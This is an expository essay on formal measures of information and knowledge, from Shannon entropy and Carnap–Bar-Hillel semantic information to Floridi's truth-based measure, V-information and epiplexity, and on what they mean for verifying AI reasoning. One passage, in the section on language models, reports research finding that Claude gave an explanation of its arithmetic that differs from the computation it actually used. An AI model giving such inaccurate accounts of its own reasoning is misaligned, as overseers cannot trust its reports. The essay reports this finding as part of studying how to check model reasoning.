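# Formal definitions and measures of information and knowledge in AI systems, and whether they support verifiable reasoning

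## What does it take to define information and knowledge exactly?

Several fields use "information" and "knowledge" as technical terms but have not settled on one meaning for either. Engineers measure information in bits, as a property of the source of the signals. Philosophers and linguists ask what a reader can learn about the world from a message. Logicians define when a person or machine knows something. Researchers now apply all of these definitions to AI systems, partly because they hope that describing exactly what information and knowledge a system holds will help people check its conclusions.

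Definitions of information differ widely, as an example from *The Relation Between Shannon Information and Semantic Information* (Weststeijn, 2022) shows. An ordinary reader of the sentence "The milk is in the fridge" learns where to find the milk. An information theorist would ask what source sent the sentence and how likely it was to appear, then calculate a number of bits that does not depend on what the sentence means. Yet both start from a range of alternatives, which a tool from logic describes precisely.

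### Worlds and statements

A possible world is one complete way things could be, settling every statement of the language in use. The term sounds grander than the tool is. Take three doors, A, B and C, each of them locked or open, and a language that can talk about nothing else. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds:

LLL, LLO, LOL, LOO, OLL, OLO, OOL, OOO

The three letters give the states of doors A, B and C, in that order, where L means locked and O means open. The language has no terms for the doors' colour, so these worlds do not specify it.

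A statement can now be identified with the set of worlds in which it is true. "A is locked" becomes the set LLL, LLO, LOL, LOO, and "at least one door is open" becomes a set of seven of the eight worlds. The words "and", "or" and "not" become operations on sets. Nolan (2012) explains in *Possible Worlds Semantics* that "and" takes the worlds that two sets have in common, so "A is locked and B is locked" keeps only LLL and LLO. "Or" combines two sets, and "not" takes all the worlds outside a set. Rules of this kind, which assign an exact meaning to each expression, make up a formal semantics.

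Philosophers disagree about what possible worlds are. David Lewis argued that they are alternate universes as real as this one, while most others think they are some kind of abstract object. The dispute hardly affects an example with eight rows of letters, and Nolan allows that worlds may serve as mere modelling devices when only the structure of meanings matters.

On this picture, learning something means ruling out worlds. *Logic and Information* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from the logician Johan van Benthem in which a waiter brings an espresso and a soda to a table for two. Either customer could have ordered the soda, so two worlds are possible. The waiter asks who ordered it, and the answer leaves only one world, so he can put down the espresso without asking again. Similarly, someone who learns that door A is locked goes from eight worlds to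 four. Measures of a sentence's information build on the worlds it excludes. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowing, counts a statement as known when it holds in every world the knower cannot rule out.

### Counting in bits

A set of worlds shows which possibilities remain, but measuring how much uncertainty remains also requires probabilities. Each of the eight worlds in the door example gets a probability, and the eight probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true. If all eight worlds are equally likely, each has probability 1/8, "A is locked" has probability 1/2, and "at least one door is open" has probability 7/8.

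Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proposed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to measure a choice among equally likely possibilities by the logarithm of their number. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and eight worlds come to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* to Shannon's theory, the mathematician Weaver explains the use of the logarithm with relays, which are simple on-off switches. Three relays have eight joint positions, four times as many as the two positions of one relay, but we would like to say that they hold three times as much information. The logarithm gives this result, since log₂ 8 is three times log₂ 2. The three doors can be treated as three relays in this calculation.

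When the possibilities are not equally likely, the measure becomes an average, which Shannon called entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here X is the unknown outcome, p(x) is the probability of a particular outcome x, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Shannon set three requirements for such a measure. It should vary smoothly with the probabilities, and it should grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. If a choice happens in two stages, the total should be the weighted sum of the stages. For example, finding out about door A (1 bit) and then about the other two (2 bits) must total the same 3 bits as finding out everything at once. He proved that only this formula, up to a choice of unit, meets all three requirements, though he thought its real justification was what one could do with it.

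Engineers can use entropy to design codes. Shannon gave the example of a source that emits four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which has an entropy of 1.75 bits. A fixed-length code would use two binary digits for every letter, but assigning the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 in order from the most common letter to the least common uses only 1.75 digits per letter on average. In this sense, entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify which outcome occurred, given the probabilities.

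The entropy is 3 bits only if the eight worlds are equally likely. If a caretaker locks each door nine times out of ten, independently of the others, LLL alone has a probability of about 0.73 and the entropy drops to about 1.4 bits, even though the doors, the language and the eight worlds are the same. The entropy therefore depends on a probability assignment that somebody has to supply and could get wrong.

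Return to the equal probabilities and put a sensor on door A. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable, here the reading Y, reduces uncertainty about another, here the state of the doors X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x|y)

H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains after the reading. A perfect sensor always leaves four equally likely worlds, which is 2 bits, so its mutual information with the doors is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

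Real sensors make mistakes, and these reduce the information a sensor provides because the receiver does not know which readings are wrong. Shannon considered a line carrying 1,000 binary digits a second, equally often 0 and 1, of which one in a hundred arrives wrong. The uncertainty about which digits are wrong comes to 0.081 bits per digit, so the line carries 919 bits a second. Simply subtracting the ten expected errors would give 990, which is too high. Shannon pointed out that the same method would give 500 bits a second for a line whose output had no connection with its input, since half the digits would be right by chance, even though tossing a coin at the receiving end would do as well. A sensor on door A with the same error rate as Shannon's line yields about 0.92 bits instead of 1, and leaves about 2.08 bits of uncertainty.

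### What the number leaves out

Shannon deliberately set meaning aside. He wrote on his first page that messages often have meaning, but that these aspects are "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telegraph must work for whichever message the sender picks, so its designer needs to know only the set of possible messages and their statistics. Weaver gave an extreme example with just two possible messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". The choice between them is one bit. He added that the bit belongs to the situation as a whole, and that it is misleading to say that either message carries it.

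In the door example, a perfect sensor on A and a perfect sensor on B therefore each give 1 bit, although the guard learns different things from them. A sensor with its wires crossed, which shows "open" whenever A is locked and "locked" whenever A is open, also gives 1 bit. Shannon treated this kind of distortion as harmless in principle, because the receiver can undo it as long as no two signals come out alike. But a guard who doesn't know about the wiring and believes the display will be wrong every time. High mutual information means that someone who knew how to read the signal could use it to find out whether the door is open, but the signal itself may still be false.

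A measure expresses an amount as a number, while a semantics defines what a statement means and when it is true, using a set of worlds. Neither helps a second person decide whether to believe the display. That person needs a verification that can be checked without trusting the system that produced it. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, call this a warrant, a statement, separate from the verdict, of what was guaranteed and on what grounds. Their test for a formal method is whether a second, independent tool could check its output. A derivation from explicit rules passes this test, but an attention map, which shows which parts of the input a network weighted most heavily, does not, even if it is informative.

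### Three checks on a piece of reasoning

Suppose a building-control system reports that door B is locked because A is open and, if A is open, then B is locked. In this report, such reasoning is verifiable if someone else can separately check whether the steps follow, whether the premises are true, and whether the formal statements express what the people concerned meant.

Logic defines entailment exactly. Premises S entail a conclusion C, written S ⊨ C, when every interpretation that satisfies S also satisfies C. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) gives this definition and the usual way to test it by machine, which is to add the denial of the conclusion to the premises and check whether any interpretation satisfies them all. If none does, the conclusion follows. In the example, the first premise removes OOL and OOO, and the second removes the four worlds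 where A is locked, leaving OLL and OLO. Adding the denial, "B is open", removes both, so the conclusion that B is locked follows. Eight worlds can be checked by hand. For larger problems there are automatic solvers, and proof checkers such as Lean, which accept a proof only if every step obeys the rules of a fixed logic.

This test accepts every conclusion when the premises contradict each other. If they include both "A is open" and "A is locked", no world satisfies them, even before the conclusion's denial is added, so "C is locked" and "C is open" both pass. Ansari and Liza therefore test separately whether the premises are consistent.

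Consistent premises can still be false, and logic alone cannot show that they are. If "A is open" came from the sensor with the crossed wires, then A is actually locked and the rule about B does not apply, so B may be open despite a valid derivation that it is locked. To know that A is open, someone has to check the door or have good grounds for trusting the sensor.

The remaining check concerns formalization, the translation of an ordinary statement into a formal language. Suppose the building manager's rule was "B is locked whenever A is open", but the translator wrote "A is open whenever B is locked". The translator's formula removes LLL and LLO, whereas the manager's rule removed OOL and OOO. Given "B is locked", a checker will certify "A is open". Every step is correct, but the manager never made that rule. *FaithSieve* (2026), a method for evaluating mathematical proofs, lists reversed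 implications among the common faults of automatic translation, along with dropped assumptions, altered quantifiers (words like "all" and "some") and replacing the statement with a different one that happens to be provable. Kekatos and colleagues call the result of such a fault a "confidently wrong certificate" and rate it worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not.

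Ansari and Liza looked for such failures in 386 derivations that human annotators had written for a collection of logic puzzles. A language model, o3-mini, translated each step into logic, and a solver tested whether it followed from the premises the annotator had cited. Every step passed in only 202 derivations (52.3%). Of the 230 failed steps, 191 did follow once the solver could use all the puzzle's premises, so the annotators had mostly cited too few premises or the wrong ones. Ansari and Liza attributed the other 39 failures to errors in human reasoning (21), translation (11) and the dataset's annotations (7). They also checked 50 steps that had passed and judged 46 of the translations faithful. The other four are more troubling, because each step passed even though the formula did not match the sentence. Fifty steps translated by one model are too few to establish a general error rate.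 The study also took the puzzles' premises as given, so it did not test whether they were true.

### Why a language model is hard to check

All of this is simplest for a system that stores its commitments as readable text. A conventional door controller might store the line "door A: locked". An inspector can read the line, work out which worlds it allows, and compare it with the door.

A language model has no such file. It is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and nobody writes its instructions by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how such networks pass data through layers of connected nodes, and how an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the output is wrong during training. The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, and they normally stay fixed after training. The numbers that the network computes while turning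 an input into an output are its hidden states, and these change with every input. A model told about three doors will answer questions about them, but neither its parameters nor its hidden states contain a labelled entry for door A. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us".

A model's explanation of its own reasoning needs checking like any other output. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel computations, one approximating the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. This is one small task on a model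 that is now old, but it is enough to show that a model's explanation can differ from the computation that produced its answer.

A model's beliefs, if that is the right word, therefore have to be inferred. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used three kinds of problem: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each of 500 cases per problem, they gave the model 16 different requests, some for a probability and some for a decision or a bet. They then fitted a single number between 0 and 1 to each case, as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict held-back answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked these answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models were much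 less predictable. They conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what capable models do, but leave open whether it is the correct philosophical description. However, their score measures coherence, so a model that was consistently wrong about every patient could score just as well.

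## How much does a sentence say?

Shannon measured how unpredictable a source is and left meaning aside. Four years later, the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel tried to measure meaning in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952). They identified the content of a sentence with the set of worlds it excludes. "A is locked" excludes the four worlds in which A is open. "A and B are locked" excludes those four and two more, LOL and LOO. This definition meets a requirement they had set beforehand, that one sentence should include all the information in another exactly when it entails the other.

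To turn a set of worlds into an amount, they used p(s), the probability of the sentence s. The two measures are:

cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ p(s)

The first, cont, is the combined probability of the excluded worlds. The second, inf, gives an answer in bits. With eight equally likely worlds, the doors give these values:

| Sentence | Worlds excluded | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is locked | 4 of 8 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
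| A and B are locked | 6 of 8 | 3/4 | 2 bits |
| A or B is locked | 2 of 8 | 1/4 | 0.415 bits |

The last sentence is false only in OOL and OOO, so its probability is 6/8 and it carries −log₂(3/4) ≈ 0.415 bits. Vaguer sentences carry less information because they are true in more cases.

The formula for inf looks like Shannon's, and inf averaged over the eight complete descriptions of the doors is 3 bits, the same as their entropy. But Shannon's probabilities describe how often a source sends a message, while Carnap and Bar-Hillel's are logical probabilities, which depend on the share of possible worlds that a sentence covers before any evidence comes in. Their measure can therefore assign an amount of information to a sentence that is false or that nobody has ever sent.

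### Why there are two measures

Carnap and Bar-Hillel needed two measures because people have two expectations about how information adds up, and no single measure satisfies both.

Suppose a guard reads that A is locked, then that B is, then that C is. None of these reports makes the others more or less likely, so each should presumably add the same amount of information. By inf, each is worth 1 bit. By cont, the first is worth 1/2, the second adds 1/4 and the third adds 1/8, because the earlier reports already excluded many of the worlds that the later ones exclude.

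Now suppose the guard reads "A is locked" and then "if A is locked, B is locked". The first sentence excludes the four worlds where A is open, and the second excludes LOL and LOO. The sentences exclude no world in common, so here too the amounts should add up. This time the cont values do, since 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The inf values do not, because 1 + 0.415 = 1.415 bits, but together the sentences mean that A and B are both locked, which is 2 bits.

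Two sentences can carry more information together than the sum of what they carry separately. This seems odd, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel defended it with a more extreme example. Suppose there are 64 equally likely possibilities and two sentences that each narrow them to 32, with only one possibility common to both lists. Each sentence alone carries 1 bit. Together they leave a single possibility and carry 6 bits, which seems right for someone who has gone from 64 candidates to one.

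The cont values of two sentences add up when the sentences exclude no world in common, and their inf values add up when the sentences are probabilistically independent. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that the everyday phrase "amount of information" covers at least two notions.

The measures also differ in how much they increase as worlds are excluded one at a time. Each exclusion adds 1/8 to cont. The first adds only 0.19 bits to inf, while the seventh, which leaves one world out of two, adds a full bit. An eighth exclusion would leave no worlds, bringing cont to its maximum of 1 and making inf infinite.

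### Contradictions

"A is locked and A is open" excludes all eight worlds, so it gets the highest possible score on both measures. This later became known as the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. Carnap and Bar-Hillel had noticed the result and accepted it. In their view, a contradiction claims so much that it is "too informative to be true". They explained that semantic information in their sense does not imply truth, so a false sentence that says a great deal is highly informative.

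The reply is consistent, but it shows that cont and inf measure how much a sentence asserts, which can differ greatly from how much a reader could learn from it. Karl Popper also held that a theory has more content the more it rules out, but he had drawn the opposite conclusion about contradictions. D'Agostino (2013), in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, quotes his argument that a self-contradictory system is uninformative because every conclusion follows from it and so none is singled out. Ansari and Liza had to test premises for consistency for the same reason.

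Popper blocked the paradox in practice by requiring a sentence to be consistent before measuring its information. This doesn't explain why the measure fails for contradictions, and it doesn't solve the opposite problem, that logical truths are assigned no information.

### What a deduction adds

A sentence that is true in every world excludes nothing, so its cont and inf are both 0. A conclusion that follows from its premises also adds 0 bits to them, however long the proof. In the building-control example, the conclusion "B is locked" excludes four worlds, but the premises had already excluded all of them.

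Carnap and Bar-Hillel gave "17 × 19 = 323" as an example of a sentence that carries no semantic information, though they allowed that it might carry a good deal of psychological information for a particular person. They explained that their measure applies to an "ideal" receiver who has a perfect memory, knows all of logic and mathematics, and grasps every consequence of what he reads. They compared this idealization to the ideal gas of physics, which is useful in theory although no actual gas is ideal. Logics of knowledge make the same idealization, called logical omniscience.

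The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka found this kind of answer unacceptable, and in 1973 he called the problem a "scandal of deduction". He argued that if proofs give us nothing objectively new, then logicians and mathematicians are practising a sort of therapy that removes mental blocks. He also objected that people using the measure could not always find out how much information they had, which he thought "well-nigh absurd". This is because no procedure can determine in every case whether one sentence follows from others in first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some" and relations between things.

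Hintikka proposed distinguishing two kinds of information. Depth information is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, which deduction never increases. Surface information can always be calculated, and it grows when a deduction introduces new individuals. For example, one can reason from "everyone has a supervisor" about a person, then her supervisor, then the supervisor's supervisor, and each step introduces someone new.

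The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) calls this attempt technically heroic but unsuccessful. The main problem is how little it covers. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) points out that surface information grows only in some deductions about relations, and never in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" that the door examples use. Hintikka accepted this. He thought conclusions in propositional logic really were trivial, because a mechanical procedure settles every question in it.

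D'Agostino and Floridi reply that a procedure can be useless even if it exists. Listing every world takes eight rows for three doors, but a 91-digit number of rows for 300 doors. They rely on the widely held conjecture that any general method has such explosive growth in some cases. If the conjecture is true, we often cannot find out in practice whether a conclusion was already "contained" in its premises.

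Their own account grades deductions by how much supposing they require. In the building-control example, the reasoner has "A is open" and a rule about what happens if A is open, and can apply the rule at once. Compare these premises:

- A or B is locked.
- If A is locked, C is locked.
- If B is locked, C is locked.

It follows that C is locked, but no rule applies directly, because the premises don't determine which of A and B is locked. The reasoner has to suppose that A is locked and see what follows, then do the same supposing that A is not locked. D'Agostino and Floridi call such suppositions virtual information, because the reasoner uses them during the argument and discards them afterwards.

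On this account, only deductions that need no virtual information are uninformative, and a program can recognize them in time that grows with the square of the input's size. Allowing suppositions, then suppositions within suppositions, gives a series of stronger logics that approaches the whole of propositional logic. Each logic remains manageable, but each level takes more computation than the last. How informative a deduction is depends on the level it needs.

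This explains better than Hintikka's proposal why a conclusion about doors can be news, and it doesn't appeal to psychology. But it gives a level, not an amount that could be compared with inf. Other definitions measure in bits what a reasoner gains by computing. D'Agostino and Floridi also don't count steps that use their basic rules for introducing and eliminating "and", "or", "not" and "if", and a different choice of basic rules could put the same deduction at a different level.

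### Making truth part of the measure

Floridi proposed a more radical answer to the contradiction paradox in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004). He argued that Carnap and Bar-Hillel were wrong to measure sentences without regard to whether they are true. In his theory, only true content counts as information, so "false information" is not information, just as a false policeman is not a policeman.

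He then measured how far a sentence is from the actual situation. A sentence can miss in two ways. If there are nine people in a library, "there are ten people in the library" is false but close, while "there is someone in the library" is true but vague. Floridi placed both on one scale, with a distance θ that runs from −1 to +1:

- An exact and complete description of the situation has θ = 0.
- A false description has θ = −e/l, where l is the number of atomic statements (the simplest ones, such as "A is locked") in it and e is the number of wrong ones.
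- A true but incomplete sentence has θ = n/N, where n is the number of worlds in which it is true and N is the number of all worlds.
- A contradiction has θ = −1, and a sentence true in every world has θ = +1.

The degree of informativeness is then ι = 1 − θ². Contradictions and logical truths both get 0, and the exact truth gets 1. Floridi's example has six atomic statements, which give 64 possible worlds. The statements could be about whether each of six doors is locked. If door A is in fact locked, the sentence "A is locked" is true, and it holds in 32 of the 64 worlds, so θ is 0.5 and ι is 0.75.

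Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, checked whether the formulas meet Floridi's conditions. A report on six doors with one mistake has θ = −1/6 and an informativeness of 0.972, which seems reasonable. A report that gets all six doors wrong has θ = −1 and an informativeness of 0. But Floridi's conditions reserve θ = −1 for contradictions, and this report is false without being contradictory, since the doors could have been as it describes.

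Contradictions cause the reverse problem. In "A is locked and A is open", exactly one of the two statements is wrong, so counting errors gives θ = −1/2 and an informativeness of 0.75. A list of six statements whose only mistake is a contradictory pair would score 0.972, the same as a consistent report with a single error. Coghill concludes that the theory fails at the task Floridi built it for.

That goes a little too far, because Floridi sets the values for contradictions and logical truths by definition, as De Medeiros (2026) notes in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*. Floridi introduced the error count only for sentences that are false but could have been true, so it need not apply to contradictions. On this reading, a contradiction does get 0, but only because Floridi stipulates that value. The report with six errors remains a problem, since the error count was meant for that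 kind of sentence.

Another doubt is that the curve 1 − θ² falls most slowly at the start. Floridi wanted the first departures from the truth to reduce informativeness the most, as with a breach of trust, but here the first of six errors lowers it by 0.028 and the sixth by 0.306. His companion measure, based on the area under the curve, does fall fastest at the start, but he worked it out only for true sentences that are too vague. Coghill drops the requirement that the first errors matter most.

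Coghill's alternative puts error and vagueness on perpendicular axes. He squares the distances to get shares for informativeness, misinformation and being uninformed, which add up to 1. Contradictions and logical truths have an informativeness of 0 because of where they fall in this space.

But the new measure, strangely, always gives a sentence and its denial the same score for informativeness. If A and B are both locked, "A and B are locked" scores 1, and so does the false sentence "A is open or B is open". Since the three shares add up to 1, the false sentence's share of misinformation is 0.

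Coghill defends the result with the puzzle of two guards at two doors, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. Someone who knows which guard is the liar can learn the right door from either, by doing the opposite of what the liar advises. But this depends on knowing which guard lies, just as the sensor with crossed wires helps only a guard who knows about the wiring. The measure seems to describe what an informed receiver could work out from a sentence rather than what the sentence says.

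### Must information be true?

These formulas reflect a disagreement over whether false statements can be information at all. Floridi (2010), in *Semantic information and the network theory of account*, holds that they cannot and cites two philosophers who agree. Fred Dretske compared false information to decoy ducks, which are not a kind of duck, and Paul Grice wrote that false information "just is not information". This view is attractive because, if information has to be true, it is easy to see how it could lead to knowledge, which also has to be true.

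The philosopher Lundgren (2019) gives several cases against requiring information to be true. When two witnesses contradict each other, a jury would ordinarily say that it has received two pieces of information and must decide which is false. Under the requirement, the jury couldn't yet say which testimony is information. Nor could anyone call a weather forecast information until they knew whether it was correct. Newton's mechanics would never have been information, since Einstein's corrections showed that it is strictly false.

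Floridi also offers a linguistic test. A male constable is both male and a constable, but a false constable is not a constable, and Floridi argues that false information is likewise not information. Lundgren answers that a false alarm is still an alarm. He also repeats an earlier criticism that the test assumes what it should prove, because one has to decide beforehand that "the earth has two moons" isn't information.

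The truth requirement also creates a logical problem for the sentence "This is not semantic information." If the sentence is true, it meets the requirement and so is semantic information, which makes it false. If it is false, it fails the requirement and so is not semantic information, which makes it true. Lundgren regards this objection as serious but not fatal.

Lundgren's solution is to separate being information from being informative. A false statement can be information, but how informative a statement is may depend on whether it is true. A contradiction would then be information without being informative, which removes the paradox. This fits ordinary speech well, but Lundgren does not offer a formula for measuring informativeness.

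How informative a sentence is depends only loosely on whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The caterer is better off being told "there will be 201 people", which is false, than "there will be between 100 and 200 people", which is true. Floridi's formula can account for this because it gives high scores to near misses. De Medeiros objects that the theory then doesn't count the near miss as information, a restriction that isn't part of the formula. Other philosophers, among them Gustavo Cevolani and Simon D'Alfonso, avoid this restriction by grading all sentences on how close they are to the truth.

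Floridi wrote in 2010 that a consensus was growing around his view, but De Medeiros surveyed the criticisms in 2026 and found no consensus. Some of the dispute is about which notion should be called "information", and either usage works if a writer is consistent.

The choice matters in practice to someone checking a statement. A guard can calculate the inf of "B is locked" without looking at the doors, but the result is the same whether B is locked or open. To calculate Floridi's θ, he must already know the state of the doors, so he doesn't need θ to work out whether the statement is true.

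### The language and the probabilities

All these measures require someone to fix a language and, for cont and inf, to assign a probability to each of its worlds. Floridi held that cont has a precise value only for an explicitly described system, with a complete list of its mutually exclusive states and a probability for each.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel showed that with equal probabilities, which look like the neutral choice, "Experience cannot teach us anything about the future". If all eight worlds are equally likely, finding A and B locked leaves the chance that C is locked at 1/2. Even after a thousand locked doors, the chance that the next one is locked would still be 1/2.

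They therefore considered another assignment. In the door example, it gives probability 1/4 to each possible number of locked doors, from zero to three, and divides that probability equally among the worlds with that number. LLL now has probability 1/4, and LLO has 1/12. "A and B are locked" has probability 1/3 and is worth 1.585 bits instead of 2. Once a guard knows it, the chance that C is locked rises to 3/4, and hearing that C is locked adds 0.415 bits instead of 1. The meanings of the sentences have not changed, and logic alone gives no basis for choosing between the two sets of numbers.

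How much a sentence says also depends on the choice of language. Suppose a more detailed vocabulary divides "open" into "closed but unlocked" and "ajar". Three doors now have 27 worlds, and if these are equally likely, "A is locked" carries 1.585 bits instead of 1. Carnap and Bar-Hillel used a very simple language of yes-or-no properties, which could not express quantities such as length and mass. They expected their results to have only restricted value for the languages of science, and nobody has a list of the worlds for English.

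Floridi's measure of distance from the truth depends on the vocabulary, even when the possible worlds stay the same. Suppose A and B are both locked, and a report describes both as open. In a language with the atomic statements "A is locked" and "B is locked", the report gets both wrong, so its informativeness is 0. A language with the atomic statements "A is locked" and "A and B are in the same state" distinguishes the same four worlds, but the report gets the first statement wrong and the second right, so its informativeness is 0.75.

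## How much can a reasoner with limited computing power extract?

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's ideal receiver learns nothing from a deduction. Shannon's theory has the same feature for computation of every kind. If X is some data, Y is what we want to know and t is any procedure that we run on X, then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Sorting, averaging or decrypting X can lose information about Y but cannot add any, by the data processing inequality. Likewise, applying a deterministic function f to X never raises its entropy, so H(f(X)) ≤ H(X).

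This is right for an engineer, because no receiver can recover what the line has lost. But it is an odd account of what a reasoner learns. An intercepted message in cipher has the same mutual information with the enemy's plans before and after decryption. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and a learning procedure, which together fit into a short program. By playing against itself, it reached superhuman play and ended up with tens of millions of parameters. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that by the standard measures it learned next to nothing. They attribute this to the measures' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

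### The shortest program

Entropy belongs to a source, so it gives no number for a single string of digits. Kolmogorov complexity does. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x and then stops:

K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer and |p| is the length of program p. Changing the computer or the programming language changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. A million repetitions of "01" have a low K because a short loop prints them. Most strings can't be shortened much, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

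No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K exceeds a million bits. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of up to a million bits can print. Trying all the shorter programs doesn't work either, because some never stop and no general method can tell which. An ordinary file compressor gives only an upper limit on K.

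Even if we could compute K, it would ignore running time. A string has low K if a short program generates it, even if that program would take longer than the age of the universe to run. K therefore obeys its own version of the data processing inequality, in which running f on x raises K by no more than the length of a program for f, plus a constant. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives the example of a program that generates every theorem the proof checker Lean accepts by listing all possible strings and running the checker on each. This program needs only a few lines of code, so mathematics has very little structure as measured by K, although a reasoner with limited time will find a great deal.

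### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited observer with one who can use only the predictors in some family V. A predictor f receives x and gives a probability to each possible y. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is 0 bits if it was certain and right, and 1 bit if it said 50%. They then define:

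H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach when they see X

H_V(Y|∅) = the lowest average loss they can reach without X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The last quantity, V-information (also called usable information), is how much the best achievable loss drops when the predictors are given X. It is never negative, because the definition requires every predictor in the family V to have a counterpart whose output does not depend on X. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

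Suppose door A is equally likely to be locked or open, and a guard encrypts the answer with a public key and sends it. The cipher adds random padding, so an eavesdropper can't encrypt "locked" and "open" and compare the results. Given the public key, only one answer fits the encrypted message, so the message has 1 bit of mutual information with the state of the door. But an eavesdropper limited to fast programs has a loss of about 1 bit with or without the message, so the V-information is close to 0. After decryption, a trivial program reads the answer with a loss of 0, so the V-information is 1 bit. The private key normally used for decryption adds no information in Shannon's sense, because the public key already determines it.

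Unlike mutual information, V-information is also asymmetric. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but as far as anyone knows, ordinary computers can't feasibly recover the primes from their product if they are large enough. For fast predictors, the primes therefore carry a lot of V-information about the product, which carries very little about them. Cryptographers call such functions one-way. Much of cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist.

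Papers differ on whether processing such as decryption creates information. Xu and colleagues write that computation can "create usable information" and that this invalidates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, says that processing only makes existing information easier to use. The mathematics is the same in both descriptions. The inequality still holds for mutual information, and V-information is a different quantity. The second description seems safer, because only the eavesdropper's ability to predict the state of the door has grown. Like mutual information, V-information still assigns a full bit to the door sensor with crossed wires.

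Mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for complex data such as images, but researchers can estimate V-information by training two models, as *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains. One model sees the input, the other gets an empty input, and the difference between their losses is the estimate. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the estimate's error. This limit typically halves when the number of examples quadruples, and it is larger for richer families of predictors.

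Finzi and colleagues object that the family V restricts how predictors run but not how anyone finds them. For example, if one key encrypts every message, some short, fast program has the private key written into it. A family that includes this program gives the encrypted messages a full bit of V-information, even if nobody could find the program. They also want to know how much a predictor must contain to predict well, which the loss alone doesn't show.

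### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues therefore count the length of the predictor as well. They start from the minimum description length principle, an older rule for choosing between models. It favours the model that gives the smallest total when we add the bits needed to write down the model to the bits needed to write down the data with the model's help. To this they add a time limit T. A program P qualifies if, within T steps, it can give the probability of any string and can also draw random samples from its own distribution. Among the qualifying programs they take the one with the smallest total:

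P* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

E stands for the average over the possible data X. The two parts of the minimum get separate names:

S_T(X) = |P*|, the epiplexity

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the time-bounded entropy

Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with a given time limit can usefully learn from the data. Time-bounded entropy is the amount of information that still looks random to that observer.

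Take a log of 1,000 entries, each recording whether a door was locked. Nine entries in ten say "locked", and the exceptions mostly follow the caretaker's rota. Suppose there are only three candidate programs, with these invented lengths:

| Program | Program length | Code length of the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats each entry as a coin toss | 50 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,050 bits |
| Expects "locked" nine times in ten | 100 bits | 469 bits | 569 bits |
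| Works out the rota | 300 bits | 100 bits | 400 bits |

The program that works out the rota has the smallest total, so the epiplexity is 300 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 100 bits. If the log stays the same but working out the rota takes longer than T allows, the best remaining program assigns "locked" a probability of 0.9. The epiplexity then falls to 100 bits and the time-bounded entropy rises to 469 bits.

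If the entries really were coin tosses, the first program would be the best one, and the log would have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A log that alternated between "locked" and "open" would be low in both, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly.

### Random-looking bits from a short seed

When a program needs random numbers, it usually stretches a short random seed of k bits into a long string of n bits by a fixed calculation. If that calculation is a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, no program running in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of k) can tell the output from truly random bits, except with a tiny advantage ε(k) that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of k. Such generators exist if one-way functions do.

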